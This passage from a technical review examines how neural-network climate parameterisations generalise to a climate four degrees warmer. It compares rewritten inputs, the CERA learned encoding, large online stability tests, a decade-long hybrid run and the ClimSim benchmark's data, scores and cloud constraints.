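The network with rewritten inputs was trained on no more warm-climate data than the standard one, so the cold data already contained most of the information it needed. The errors during training also support this. As the standard network trained on the cold planet, its error on the warm planet grew. With rewritten inputs, that error mostly fell, so the network was learning relationships that also held in the warm climate.

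The difference between warming and cooling also disappears, since both error ratios are now about 1.2. O'Gorman and Dwyer had explained this difference by noting that nothing in a cool climate resembles the warm tropics, but much of the cool climate apparently does once the inputs are rewritten.

All this supports the view that inputs outside the training range cause most of the offline error. But the formulas also do some of the physics in advance, as well as bringing inputs back into range. Relative humidity already combines temperature and humidity, and buoyancy links the air near the surface to the air above. The comparison can't separate the benefit of this built-in physics from the benefit of a familiar range. The built-in physics probably does help, since the formulas with the smallest shifts did not always generalise best.

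The benefit of rewriting the inputs is also fairly specific to warming. When Beucler and colleagues took networks from the cold aquaplanet to the cold planet with continents, rewriting cut the error from 1,098 to 297, but a linear regression with standard inputs had an error of only 242. From the warm aquaplanet to the warm planet with continents, rewriting cut the error only from 1,354 to 1,241. In the opposite direction, from the cold planet with continents to the cold aquaplanet, it raised the error from 247 to 312. Adding dropout and a rescaling layer to the networks with rewritten inputs reduced these three errors to 224, 567 and 229. Under warming, however, the same additions raised the error from 422 to 483 on the aquaplanet and from 292 to 346 with continents.

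An independent test found a more modest benefit from using relative humidity alone. In *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering*, Germain, Balogh and colleagues (2025) trained networks to copy a conventional convection formula in a French atmosphere model. In offline tests at +4 K, using relative humidity gave smaller errors than using the standard humidity input at nearly all levels. The errors were still larger than in the present climate, which the researchers attribute to the inputs they had not rewritten.

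Beucler and colleagues' tests were all offline, so they don't show whether networks with rewritten inputs stay accurate once their own errors feed back into those inputs. Germain and colleagues found that using relative humidity only partly fixed the problem in a running model too.

### Learning the transformation

Finding the formulas took physical insight and a lot of trial and error. Liu and O'Gorman built CERA (Climate-invariant Encoding through Representation Alignment) to find a suitable transformation automatically. They tested it on the two SAM climates that Beucler and colleagues had used, which are 4 degrees apart.

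CERA consists of three networks that train together:

1. The encoder takes the temperature and water content at each of 30 levels and turns them into three new numbers per level. It treats every level separately and in the same way.
2. The decoder tries to recover the original temperature and water content from all three numbers.
3. The predictor takes two of the three numbers at each level and calculates the effects of small-scale processes, such as the transport of heat and water by storms and the conversion of cloud water into rain.

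Training reduces a weighted sum of three errors:

total = (1 − a − b) × reconstruction error + a × prediction error + b × alignment error

The reconstruction error measures how well the decoder recovers the inputs, in both climates. The prediction error compares the predictor's outputs with the correct ones, in the cooler climate only. The alignment error is the earth mover's distance between the encoded numbers from the two climates. For a single quantity, this distance is the average gap between the two samples' values when they are sorted and paired in order. If the cool sample is 1, 4, 6 and the warm sample is 2, 5, 9, the gaps are 1, 1 and 3 and the distance is about 1.7. CERA calculates this distance for each aligned number at each level and averages the results.

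The reconstruction error penalises an encoder that returns the same number for every column, which would have perfect alignment but be useless. To recover the temperature, the decoder must also be able to distinguish a warm column from a cool one. The third number at each level, which neither the alignment error nor the predictor uses, can carry that information. Liu and O'Gorman still had to limit the weight on alignment. They chose a = 0.01 and b = 0.0001, the largest value of b they tested at which the encoded numbers did not collapse towards a constant.

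CERA therefore needs columns from the warmer climate, but not the correct tendencies for them. This is an advantage because only the tendencies require a detailed cloud simulation. Liu and O'Gorman suggest taking the columns from an ordinary climate model, or from observed weather with simulated warming added. In their test, however, the warm columns came from the same detailed simulation that supplied the correct tendencies for scoring. Columns from an ordinary model might have the wrong humidity in the tropics, and the test doesn't show how much that would affect CERA's predictions.

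### CERA against the hand-made formulas

Liu and O'Gorman trained each model with five seeds. These are the average offline R² values over all outputs:

| Model | Training climate | +4K |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inputs | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| CERA | 0.75 | 0.53 |

CERA has the best scores in both climates. But its score drops by 0.22 under warming, compared with 0.26 for the hand-made inputs, so much of its lead at +4K already existed in the training climate. The hand-made inputs also gave the most consistent results across seeds. A version of CERA without the alignment error did better than standard inputs with every seed, but it was worse and less consistent than full CERA.

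The hand-made inputs recover less than half of the loss here, although the warming is only half as large as on Beucler and colleagues' aquaplanet, where they removed nearly all of the excess error. The comparison isn't exact, because the outputs and scores differ. No model in the table was trained on correct outputs from the warm climate, so we can't tell how much of the remaining drop is due to the warm climate being less predictable. Still, it would be unwise to expect these inputs to remove nearly all of the excess error in every model.

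The methods also make different errors in rainfall. At +4K, the network with standard inputs greatly overestimates tropical rain, especially the extremes. The network with hand-made inputs produces too little rain of almost every intensity. CERA closely matches the frequency of the heaviest rain, above 300 mm per day, but produces too little rain between 40 and 300 mm per day. It also loses accuracy in the lowest layer of the tropical atmosphere.

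These results leave out radiation, which Liu and O'Gorman removed from the outputs because it was unclear whether the same transformation would suit both radiation and moist processes. In a second version, they included radiative heating, added distance from the equator as a stand-in for sunlight, and combined the outputs into one energy tendency and one water tendency, to match the earlier study more closely. CERA was still the best in the training climate, but at +4K it did about as well as the hand-made inputs. The second version differs from the first in several ways, so radiation may not be why CERA's lead disappeared. Either way, the evidence that a learned transformation generalises better than the hand-made one is fairly weak.

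### Whether someone must know the answer in advance

One objection to rewriting inputs by hand is that it only works if someone already knows which quantities will stay the same. This is not much of a problem for humidity, because climate scientists have expected since the 1960s that relative humidity would stay roughly constant. Theory was not enough to choose the other two formulas, so Beucler and colleagues ranked the candidates by how well networks generalised from the cold aquaplanet to the reference one, which is 4 degrees warmer. That ranking required correct outputs from a second climate, even though the final networks trained on only one. They fixed the formulas before testing them on the still warmer planet and in the other models, so those tests were fair. But someone with only observations of today's climate could not have chosen the formulas this way.

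CERA removes the need for a hand-made formula but still requires some judgement. Its encoder treats each level separately, so it can't calculate plume buoyancy, which depends on the air near the surface. Strictly speaking, it can't calculate relative humidity either, because it doesn't receive pressure. CERA still does at least as well as the hand-made formulas, which suggests that other transformations can work too. But Liu and O'Gorman had to decide which processes could share a transformation. They also kept the third, unaligned number partly because it slightly improved the predictions for ice in the warmer climate, which they could only know by looking at the correct outputs there. They accept that some processes may have no climate-invariant form.

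None of these inputs is exactly invariant, but exact invariance would cause its own problem. If the rewritten columns as a whole had exactly the same distribution in both climates, the network's predictions would too, because the network is a fixed function. It would then predict today's mix of light and heavy rain for a world 4 degrees warmer. In the SAM simulations, the heaviest rain becomes more common with warming, so some of those predictions would be wrong.

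*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves more generally that if the correct outputs are distributed differently in two settings, aligning the inputs trades off against keeping the total error across both settings small. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives the extreme case for classifiers. If the inputs are perfectly aligned and the classifier makes no errors in training, its error in the new setting must exceed half the distance, by a standard measure, between the two distributions of correct outputs.

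Neither method comes close to perfect alignment. Both compare one quantity at a time, so combinations of quantities can still change with the climate, and buoyancy near the tropopause shifts a great deal. Without these remaining shifts, the networks might not be able to predict heavier rain at all. Losing some of the information about how much stronger storms become could explain the shortfall in rain with the hand-made inputs and in part of CERA's range, but so could other errors. The best amount of alignment is therefore less than the maximum, and finding it would require correct outputs from a warmer climate, which both methods were designed to do without.

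## Learned components run inside a climate model four degrees warmer

Most of the evidence for rewritten inputs comes from offline tests, but climate projections are run online. The 2018 papers ran a few parameterisations online in warmer climates. A later experiment tested more than a thousand networks for a year each, and most of them crashed. Another ran a single network for ten years in a climate 4 degrees warmer than its training climate, and its results were about as good as a conventional model's.

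### 1,320 networks on a warmer ocean planet

Online results vary so much between networks that Lin and colleagues trained 330 networks for each of four input designs. They trained them all on the cooler of their two aquaplanets and ran them in both climates. They chose each network's number of layers (4 to 11), layer width and several training settings at random. The host model was SPCAM 3, a multi-scale model with 30 levels and a 30-minute time step, which they kept in a single season.

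The baseline inputs were temperature, specific humidity, surface pressure, sunlight and the two surface heat fluxes. The other designs used relative humidity, and two of them had extra inputs. The table shows how many runs lasted the whole year on the warmer planet.

| Input design | Runs that lasted the year at +4K |
|---|---|
| Specific humidity (baseline) | 4.5% |
| Relative humidity | 13% |
| Expanded inputs: relative humidity, north–south wind, ozone and the sun's angle | 23% |
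| Previous tendencies: relative humidity, and the heating and moistening from the step before | 14% |

All four designs had larger offline errors in the warmer climate, where the baseline did worse than a linear regression. The expanded inputs gave lower offline errors than relative humidity alone in the training climate but higher errors in the warmer one, possibly because the networks had overfitted to some of the extra inputs. Yet the expanded inputs had the most surviving runs, so even an offline test in the warmer climate was a poor guide to which design would keep running.

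Lin and colleagues also checked whether networks that do well online in the training climate also do well in the warmer one. Among networks that survived the year in both, errors in one climate explained much of the variation in the other, with an R² of 0.82 for temperature and 0.61 for humidity. Without the baseline design, these values fall to 0.4 and 0.25. At most about 15 networks (4.5% of 330) used the baseline design, out of a total of at most about 180, which means that a small group of poor networks produced much of the apparent link. Among the better designs, choosing the network with the lowest error in today's climate gives only limited assurance that it will do well in a warmer one. The networks with the lowest errors in the warmer climate all used previous tendencies, but the best of these in one climate were not necessarily the best in the other.

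### How a small error grows

A larger study by the same group helps to explain why so many runs fail. Lin, Yu and colleagues trained 2,970 networks of nine designs and ran them for a year in the training climate only (*Sampling Hybrid Climate Simulation at Scale to Reliably Improve Machine Learning Parameterization*, 2023; final version *Navigating the Noise*, 2025). Networks of the standard design had a typical offline heating error of about 2 K per day, or 0.04 K per time step. Most of that error probably varies from step to step and largely cancels out.

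A bias accumulates rather than cancelling out. Suppose a network heats one level by an extra 0.001 K, a fortieth of the typical error, at every half-hour step. After the 17,520 steps in a year, the level would be 17.5 K too warm if nothing opposed the bias.

Normally something does oppose it. Air that is too warm gives off more infrared radiation, for example, and so cools faster. But the networks in both studies replaced the radiation scheme as well as the cloud-resolving model, so they had to learn much of this opposing effect from examples. The outcome depends heavily on whether they did:

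- If the network's response would remove an error over about 20 days, the level settles at about 1 K too warm.
- If the network has the sign wrong, and responds to extra warmth with extra heating at the same rate, the error reaches 18 K after 60 days.

The 20 days are only an illustration, but Lin and colleagues speculated about a sign error of this kind in an earlier version of their study. They suggested that their networks had overfitted a positive feedback in the upper troposphere, so that warmer air led the networks to predict more heating. The timing of the crashes also suggests that errors reinforce themselves. Crashes were most common in the first month, when a steady bias of 0.001 K per step would have added only about 1.4 K.

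When the sea is warmer, much of the tropics soon falls outside the training range, so the network's bias at each step is likely to be larger. The network also has to extrapolate its response to errors. As the atmosphere drifts further from the training data, the network's predictions become even less reliable.

A run can drift out of the training range even when the climate hasn't changed, so relative humidity should help in the training climate too, and it did. Replacing it with specific humidity raised the offline moistening error in that climate by less than 0.5%, but cut the share of runs that lasted the year from 42.7% to 16.6%. On stored data from three climates (4 degrees cooler, unchanged and 4 degrees warmer), the same replacement raised the heating error by about 75%. The version with specific humidity therefore extrapolates worse offline and crashes more often online.

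In the same study, offline scores on the three climates predicted online error worse than scores on the training climate alone for nearly all designs, and much worse for some. With specific humidity, for example, the rank correlation between offline moistening error and online humidity error (1 if the networks rank in the same order on both) fell from 0.81 to 0.30. If leaving the training range were the main cause of online error, the three-climate scores should have predicted it better. They may have done worse because a failing run produces combinations of temperature and humidity that occur in none of the three climates. The comparison also excludes runs that crashed, so it gives little evidence about what causes crashes.

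### Whether the crashes count against warming

It is tempting to read the survival rates of 4.5% to 23% as the damage done by 4 degrees of warming. But many of these networks might have crashed in the training climate too, and the stress test gives survival rates only for the warmer one. The larger study has rates for the training climate, though for somewhat different designs. These are the closest matches, where "memory" means the tendencies from the previous step:

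| Design in the stress test | Survived at +4K | Closest design in the larger study | Survived in the training climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded inputs | 23% | No memory (almost the same inputs) | 10.0% |
| Previous tendencies | 14% | Standard (also has wind, ozone and the sun's angle) | 42.7% |
| Specific humidity | 4.5% | Specific humidity (also has memory, wind, ozone and the sun's angle) | 16.6% |

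The networks with expanded inputs are the best match, and they survived more often in the warmer climate. The gap of 13 percentage points is too large to be chance with 330 networks in each group. Networks with previous tendencies survived less often in the warmer climate, which suggests a large loss from warming. The specific humidity designs are the hardest to compare, because only the one in the larger study had memory. Removing memory from the standard design cut survival by about three quarters. A similar cut would lower the survival rate of the specific humidity design with memory from 16.6% to about 4%, roughly the rate in the warmer climate.

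The two studies also trained their networks differently. The stress test drew learning rates (how far each training step moves the network's parameters) from a range covering three orders of magnitude, while the larger study's range covered only one. The larger study also left out moisture in the top five levels. Such choices can matter as much as the climate. For example, training to minimise the average absolute error instead of the squared error raised survival from 42.7% to 75.1%. So the published rates don't show how many of the crashes warming caused, or even that it caused any. Comparing survival rates for the same 1,320 networks in the training climate and the warmer one would show this.

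Survival is also a poor measure of accuracy. In the larger study, the networks trained on absolute error survived most often but had the largest humidity errors, about 0.76 g/kg compared with 0.42 g/kg for the standard design. Removing dropout lowered the error to 0.34 g/kg but also lowered survival to 28.5%.

Both studies compare errors only for runs that completed the year, so a design whose worst networks crash can look more accurate than one whose worst networks keep running. In the stress test, the errors come from about 15 runs for the baseline and about 76 for the expanded inputs. Lin and colleagues looked for this bias in the larger study by following each design's median error through the year. If crashes had removed enough bad runs to change a comparison, two designs should have swapped ranks during that time. The only swaps were between designs whose errors were already statistically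 indistinguishable. This is reassuring, but the check uses monthly averages, so it leaves out the many runs that crashed before completing a month. It also doesn't cover the warmer climate, where even fewer runs survived.

The networks that completed their runs in both climates give better evidence of a loss of skill, since each can be compared with itself. Lin and colleagues found that almost all of them had larger humidity errors in the warmer climate. Part of this increase would occur without any loss of skill. At the same relative humidity, air 4 degrees warmer contains about a quarter more vapour, so an error of the same proportion is about a quarter larger in g/kg.

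Lin and colleagues conclude that better inputs help but can't yet replace training on several climates. They tested only plain feed-forward networks, which were the easiest to connect to the host model, so they leave open whether more sophisticated networks would also need that training.

### Ten years in a warmer climate

In December 2025, Han, Zhang and colleagues reported a success with a more sophisticated network in *A Decadal Hybrid GCM Simulation Using Deep‐Learning‐Based Cloud and Convection Parameterization*. They trained it on one year of present-day climate simulated by a multi-scale model with continents, mountains and seasons. They then put it into CAM5, a conventional atmosphere model from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, and ran the hybrid for ten years with today's sea temperatures and ten more with the sea 4 degrees warmer.

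Both runs were stable, and neither drifted in total energy or water vapour. The warmer run started from a present-day atmosphere, so it went through the whole transition to the warmer climate. Han and colleagues compared the warmer run with five years of the multi-scale model under the same warming, and with a run of CAM5 using its ordinary formulas. Errors in the table are differences from the multi-scale model.

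| | Hybrid | CAM5 |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE of average rainfall, +4K | 0.92 mm/day | 0.89 mm/day |
| Mean error in surface temperature over land and ice, +4K | +0.54 K | −0.92 K |
| Average rainfall on very wet days, present climate (multi-scale model: 19.5 mm/day) | 19.7 mm/day | 15.4 mm/day |
| Simulated years per day of computing (multi-scale model: 0.49) | 5.2 | 26 |

The hybrid's most impressive result is its simulation of heavy rain. Han and colleagues define a very wet day as one above the 95th percentile for its location in the present climate. With warming, rainfall on such days increased by an average of 2.7 mm per day in the multi-scale model. The hybrid reproduced most of this increase, though its increase was too weak over parts of the equatorial Pacific and Indian Oceans. CAM5 greatly underestimated the increase. Both the hybrid and CAM5 reproduced the extra warming of the upper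 troposphere and the southward shift of the southern jet stream.

The hybrid's average rainfall is less impressive than it looks. It is about as close to the multi-scale model's as CAM5's is, even though the network was trained to copy that model and CAM5's formulas were not built to match it. The hybrid also has some large errors. It produces far too much cloud water, for reasons Han and colleagues can't explain, and its relative humidity is off by up to 50% high above the poles, compared with up to 30% for CAM5. Its tropical lower atmosphere is too dry by about 1 g/kg.

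But most of these errors have much the same pattern in the present climate, so warming did not cause them. This matters more than their size when judging how well the network generalises. Four degrees of warming made the network only a little worse, if at all. The shortage of water vapour is one of the few errors that clearly grew.

### Why this network may have succeeded

The amount of warming doesn't explain the difference from the stress test, since both experiments raised the temperature of the whole sea surface by 4 degrees. Nor do rewritten inputs, because Han and colleagues used ordinary specific humidity. Several other things differed:

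- **Training climate.** It had continents and seasons, which also went with a smaller loss in Beucler and colleagues' offline tests.
- **Network.** Han and colleagues used a convolutional network with 22 layers. Each layer applies the same small calculation at every height, looking at three neighbouring levels at a time. What the network learns about heating at 12 km can therefore carry over to 14 km, which should help when storms reach higher.
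- **Memory.** The network receives the state of the column at the two previous steps as well as the current one, along with the tendencies, cloud water and cloud ice that it predicted at those steps.
- **Large-scale tendencies.** It also receives the rates at which winds, radiation and turbulence near the surface are heating and moistening the column.
- **Radiation.** CAM5's own radiation scheme stays in place, so the network doesn't have to learn that warm air radiates more.

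The large-scale tendencies may be especially useful. In the tropics, heating from storms roughly balances cooling from radiation and rising air, in both warm and cool climates. A network that receives the rate at which everything else is cooling the column as input can therefore make a good first estimate of the heating from storms. The radiation scheme could matter because it supplies some of the opposing effect that keeps a small bias from growing. Both explanations are plausible, but Han and colleagues tested neither.

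The researchers also retrained the network with some inputs removed and ran it again in both climates. Without the memory inputs, atmospheric water vapour rose rapidly within days, and the hybrid crashed on day 28 in the present climate and on day 10 in the warmer one. Without the inputs for sunlight, infrared radiation from the surface and the share of land in each cell, the hybrid ran for ten years, but its atmosphere became much too dry and it produced 0.65 mm per day too much rain in the warmer climate. Training on half as many columns mainly increased the errors at high latitudes.

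The network without memory crashed in both climates, but sooner at +4K, which suggests that warming speeds up an existing instability. The test therefore shows that memory keeps this hybrid stable, but not that memory lets it generalise to a warmer world. In earlier offline tests, Han and colleagues had found that memory and the convolutional layers both helped the network handle warming, but they did not run a plain feed-forward network online for comparison.

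Each of these tests also used a single network. Lin and colleagues estimate that detecting the effect of removing dropout takes about 29 networks per design, and detecting the much smaller effect of removing ozone takes 384. The most accurate of their 2,970 networks, judged by its average temperatures at each latitude and height, used specific humidity, one of the less stable designs. Testing only that network would have led to the wrong conclusion about humidity inputs. The large study's results on memory match Han and colleagues', since survival fell from 42.7% to 10.0% without it. However, Han and colleagues cite work with another multi-scale model, E3SM-MMF, in which memory did not improve stability.

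Han and colleagues' single network shows that a learned parameterisation trained only on the present climate can run stably for a decade at +4K, but not how often the same design would succeed with another seed. They also argue that the network has learned the underlying physics, because relative humidity stays nearly constant under warming and rainfall keeps the right relationship to rising air. The host model is probably partly responsible for both results, since it still calculates the winds, the radiation and the evaporation from the sea, which help to determine humidity and where air rises.

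## How ClimSim is built, how models are scored on it, and what it leaves out

Most of the groups described so far trained their networks on their own simulations and reported their own error measures, so nobody can say, for example, whether Han and colleagues' network is better than the best of Lin and colleagues' 1,320. ClimSim is meant to make such comparisons possible. It is a public collection of training data from one multi-scale model, with fixed test years and standard scores. Yu, Hannah and colleagues (2023) released it with the scores of six networks as baselines. The later *ClimSim-Online* paper added software for running a network inside the host model.

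All of ClimSim's data describe today's climate, so a ClimSim score can't directly measure how much skill a network loses under warming. But the online tests show what happens when a network's own errors push its inputs outside the range of its training data, and such inputs are also much of the problem in a warmer climate.

### Three datasets from one simulator

Yu and colleagues generated the data with E3SM-MMF. The cloud-resolving model inside each column takes steps of 10 seconds, or 120 for every 20-minute step of the host model. In the runs with continents, the sea surface temperature and sea ice follow an average year for 2005–2014, which repeats without change. Yu and colleagues saved every column at every time step for ten simulated years, and did this three times:

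| Dataset | Columns | Grid spacing | Samples | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High resolution, with continents | 21,600 | 1.5° | 5.7 billion | 41.2 TB |
| Low resolution, with continents | 384 | 11.5° | 100 million | 744 GB |
| Low resolution, aquaplanet | 384 | 11.5° | 100 million | 744 GB |

A sample is one column at one time step. A day has 72 steps and the model's years have 365 days, so the totals are

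21,600 × 72 × 3,650 = 5,676,480,000

384 × 72 × 3,650 = 100,915,200

These totals overstate how much variety the data contain. A column usually changes little in 20 minutes, and neighbouring columns often share the same weather. Most published results also use only a small part of the data. Yu and colleagues trained their main baselines on seven years of the low-resolution dataset with continents and kept every seventh time step, which leaves about 10 million columns, or 0.2% of the 5.7 billion. (Seven and 72 have no common factor, so the samples still cover every time of day.)

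Each of the 384 columns in the low-resolution grid covers about 1.3 million km², more than twice the area of France. The cloud-resolving model inside each column has 64 columns of its own, each 2 km wide, so a slice of cloud 128 km long represents a region more than 1,100 km across. Columns on the high-resolution grid are about 150 km across, only slightly more than the length of the slice.

### What a network receives and returns

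The standard task has 124 inputs and 128 outputs. The inputs are temperature and specific humidity at 60 levels, plus surface pressure, incoming sunlight and the two surface heat fluxes. The outputs are the heating and moistening tendencies at the same 60 levels, plus rain, snow and six kinds of radiation at the surface.

The full task has 617 inputs and 368 outputs. It adds cloud water, cloud ice and wind in two directions, both as inputs and as tendencies to predict. The outputs are six tendencies at each of 60 levels, plus the same eight surface quantities (6 × 60 + 8 = 368). The other extra inputs include snow depth, the share of land in the cell, and the amounts of ozone, nitrous oxide and methane, but not carbon dioxide. A network trained on ClimSim therefore can't respond to an increase in carbon dioxide, and neither could Rasp and colleagues' 2018 network.

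The host model needs all 368 outputs, because it has to update the clouds and winds as well as the temperature and humidity. Most of the published baselines predict only 128, so they can't replace the cloud-resolving model as they stand.

The data also contain something that is not on either list. Zheng, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Workflows in Climate Modeling*, explain that ClimSim stores each column immediately before and immediately after the cloud-resolving calculation. Everything else in the model, mainly the movement of air between columns, happens between one "after" and the next "before". Anyone can therefore work out its effect:

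large-scale tendency = (state before this calculation − state after the previous one) ÷ 1,200 s

If a level is at 260.06 K at the end of one calculation and 260.01 K at the start of the next, the rest of the model has cooled it by 0.05 K, or about 0.00004 K per second. Han and colleagues gave their network rates of change like this as inputs, which may be one reason it worked in a warmer climate.

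### Training years and test years

Each simulation ran for ten years and two months. Yu and colleagues discarded the first month, when the model was still settling down, and used the next eight years for training and validation (choosing between versions of a network). They then skipped a month and kept the last two years for testing. Without the gap, the first test columns would have been nearly the same as the last columns used for training and validation, and a network could have scored well on them by memorizing the earlier data.

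The ClimSim paper trains its own baselines on the first seven years and validates them on the eighth. It advises others to leave at least a month between these two periods as well, but its own validation year begins as soon as the training years end. The missing gap probably matters little, since it affects only the first weeks of the validation year.

A more important limitation is that the test years have the same sea temperatures as the training years. The weather differs but the climate is the same, so every standard ClimSim score is an in-distribution score. Several groups have therefore made harder tests by leaving whole seasons out of the training data.

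### The offline scores

Yu and colleagues report four measures for each output: the mean absolute error (MAE), RMSE, R² and a score for networks that predict a range of outcomes. To compare quantities with different units, they convert most errors to watts per square metre. For heating, the conversion is

energy = (c ÷ g) × layer thickness in pascals × tendency

where c is the heat capacity of air and g the acceleration due to gravity, as before. Heating of 0.00005 K per second in a layer 50 hPa thick comes to about 26 W/m². For rain, they use the energy released when the water condensed, so 1 mm per day is about 29 W/m².

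These are their results for heating and rain. They added the U-Net, in the last row, to the original six in 2025.

| Baseline | How it works | Heating MAE | Heating R² | Rain MAE | Rain R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Applies the same small calculation at every height | 2.59 | 0.63 | 37.8 | 0.08 |
| Encoder-decoder | Compresses the column to five numbers, then expands them | 2.86 | 0.54 | 37.3 | −17.9 |
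| Heteroskedastic regression | Predicts an average and a spread for each output | 2.85 | 0.57 | 42.4 | −68.4 |
| Plain feed-forward network | Connects every unit to every unit in the next layer | 2.68 | 0.59 | 34.3 | −38.7 |
| Randomized prior network | Combines 128 plain networks | 2.69 | 0.62 | 37.5 | −67.9 |
| Conditional variational autoencoder | Generates random samples of possible outputs | 2.73 | 0.59 | 38.8 | −0.9 |
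| U-Net | Processes the column at several vertical scales | 2.51 | 0.65 | 32.6 | −0.9 |

The U-Net does best on nearly every output, but the models differ little on heating, where the worst error is 14% larger than the best. The convolutional network and the three baselines that predict a range do better in the upper atmosphere, while the plain network and the U-Net do better lower down, where most of the air is.

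The ranking also depends on how much tuning each design received. Yu and colleagues tried 8,257 combinations of settings for the plain network, and 300 each for the heteroskedastic regression and the autoencoder. The encoder-decoder mostly kept the settings that an earlier study had chosen for a different model of an aquaplanet. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of a design from the effect of its settings.

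Even the scaling of the outputs can greatly affect scores. In *Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes in a Comprehensive Atmospheric Model*, Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues (2024) trained a plain network on the full task and got much better scores for wind and cloud than Yu and colleagues had. They attribute the improvement to scaling each output separately at each level. In the original version, errors in wind and cloud counted for so little during training that the network hardly learned to predict either. Hu and colleagues didn't test the effect of scaling on its own, but their explanation is plausible, so a low baseline score isn't good evidence that a quantity is hard to predict.

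Three of the baselines can predict a range of outcomes, which suits a task where two columns with identical inputs can have different correct outputs. Yu and colleagues score them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better:

CRPS = average distance from the samples to the truth − half the average distance between two samples

A range that is too wide increases the first term, and one that is too narrow gets little benefit from the second. For a network that returns a single value, the second term is zero and CRPS equals MAE, so CRPS can be used to compare the two kinds of network. The heteroskedastic regression has a CRPS of 2.16 for heating, which beats the U-Net's 2.51, although its MAE is one of the worst. For rain, the randomized prior network's 30.1 beats the U-Net's 32.6. The U-Net stays ahead for sunlight absorbed at the surface. MAE alone therefore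 understates how well the networks that predict a range perform.

In offline tests, all of the original six baselines except the plain network and the encoder-decoder systematically underestimate heavy rain and snow. Averages hide this error, which may be the most worrying offline result for a warmer climate, where extreme rain is more frequent.

### How a rain score can reach −68

A rain R² of −68 looks like a catastrophe, but the heteroskedastic regression's MAE for rain is only 24% larger than the plain network's. The cause, as mentioned earlier, is that Yu and colleagues average R² over locations. Suppose that there are 100 cells, and that a network scores a respectable 0.7 in 99 of them and −7,000 in the last, which is in a desert:

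(99 × 0.7 − 7,000) ÷ 100 ≈ −69

R² can fall to −7,000 without a large error, because it compares the network's errors with the natural variation at each location, and desert rainfall hardly varies. If the true rain rate typically differs from its average by 0.01 mm per day, and the network is typically wrong by 0.84 mm per day, then R² is 1 − 84², or about −7,055. That 0.84 mm error is smaller than the plain network's average error over the whole globe, which is 1.2 mm per day.

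The desert cell is an invented example, but the published scores show the same pattern. The convolutional network has the best rain R² in the table, although three of the original six models have a smaller MAE. Yu and colleagues also report scores for a second plain network with the same inputs and outputs as the first. Its MAE for rain is almost identical (33.9 against 34.3), but its R² is −1.5 instead of −38.7. Rain R² is useless for ranking designs because it can differ this much between two nearly equal networks.

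Yu and colleagues don't report a global R² for moistening or snow, because moistening barely varies in the upper atmosphere and snow barely varies in the tropics. At one level near the top of the model, the U-Net's R² for moistening is about −245 trillion. Hu and colleagues avoid much of the problem by pooling all columns before they calculate R² at each level, so their values can't be compared with those in the table, even for the same network.

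Rain forecasts improved a lot when Yu and colleagues gave a plain network the full set of inputs and outputs. Its MAE for rain fell from 33.9 to 23.7 and its R² rose from −1.5 to 0.83. The cloud water and ice among the inputs probably help, since rain forms from them. Yu and colleagues' own figures show that the R² for heating fell from 0.63 to 0.54 on the high-resolution data, although they describe the improvement as uniform across outputs and at both resolutions.

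### Running the networks in the host model

Offline scores give little indication of whether a network will keep running, so ClimSim-Online lets people test that. Gavin Schmidt said hybrid models were scarce partly because it was difficult to join Python networks to Fortran climate models. Yu and colleagues did this once so that users don't have to, and put the result in a container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. The container works on a laptop, a cluster or a rented cloud machine. The user saves a trained network in a standard format, loads it into the container and starts the simulation.

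Yu and colleagues propose two measures of online error: the RMSE of monthly averages and, for simulations that stay stable for several years, the zonal mean bias. The bias is the difference between the hybrid and reference simulations after each is averaged over time and around each band of latitude. It shows where the hybrid is too warm or too cold, but errors in the same band can cancel. A hybrid that is 3 degrees too warm over half of a band and 3 degrees too cold over the other half has a bias of zero and an RMSE of 3 degrees. Yu and colleagues call the two measures a minimal and preliminary evaluation. Neither covers extreme rain or the daily cycle of storms.

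Hu and colleagues provided the first results, testing a plain network and three versions of the U-Net. They trained each design three times with different settings. Every run with the plain network soon crashed, but all nine U-Net runs completed the year.

Even in runs that completed the year, the U-Nets without any constraint on clouds developed unacceptably large errors within months, with a temperature RMSE above 10 K. Hu and colleagues gave one version extra inputs, including the large-scale tendencies and the network's own predictions from the two previous steps. These inputs raised the offline R² for almost every output at almost every level, but did not improve the online results. This seems to conflict with Han and colleagues' hybrid, which crashed without its memory inputs, and with Lin and colleagues' finding that memory greatly helped runs avoid crashing. But with only three runs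 per design, Hu and colleagues could easily have missed an effect, and they say a larger sample may be necessary.

### The cloud constraint

Hu and colleagues traced the problem to unrealistic clouds. By the tenth month, one of the unconstrained simulations had large amounts of liquid cloud near the top of the tropical troposphere, where the air is far too cold for it, and too much ice cloud in the stratosphere. Neither occurs in the training data. The network did not remove these clouds and kept making predictions from columns unlike any it was trained on.

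They added two rules. The first comes from the cloud-resolving model's own code, which doesn't track liquid and ice separately. It calculates the total amount of cloud and then divides it according to temperature:

liquid share = (T − 253.16) ÷ 20, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1

All cloud is liquid above 273.16 K (0°C) and ice below 253.16 K (−20°C). At −15°C, a quarter is liquid. The constrained network predicts one change in total cloud rather than separate changes in liquid and ice, and a formula then divides the cloud between the two based on the new temperature. The formula is exact only within the cloud-resolving model, but Hu and colleagues checked that it also holds well for column averages.

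The second rule deletes all cloud above the tropopause. Hu and colleagues place the tropopause at the lowest level where the pressure is below 400 hPa and the potential temperature rises by more than 10 K per kilometre. Potential temperature is the temperature air would have if brought to a standard pressure near the surface. Where it rises steeply with height, the air is very stable and storms can rarely push through. The rule is an approximation, because the strongest storms occasionally send cloud into the stratosphere. It applies only when the network runs inside the host model, and the network does not need retraining.

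With both rules in place, the temperature RMSE levelled off after two months and stayed around 2 K for the rest of the year. The error in water vapour stayed below 1 g/kg. In some months the errors were no larger than the differences between repeated runs of E3SM-MMF. Hu and colleagues continued two of the simulations for five years, until they reached the time limit on their computing cluster, and found no significant drift. The five-year average temperature had an RMSE of 0.99 K in the first and 1.21 K in the second. Average rainfall in the first was off by 0.96 mm per day.

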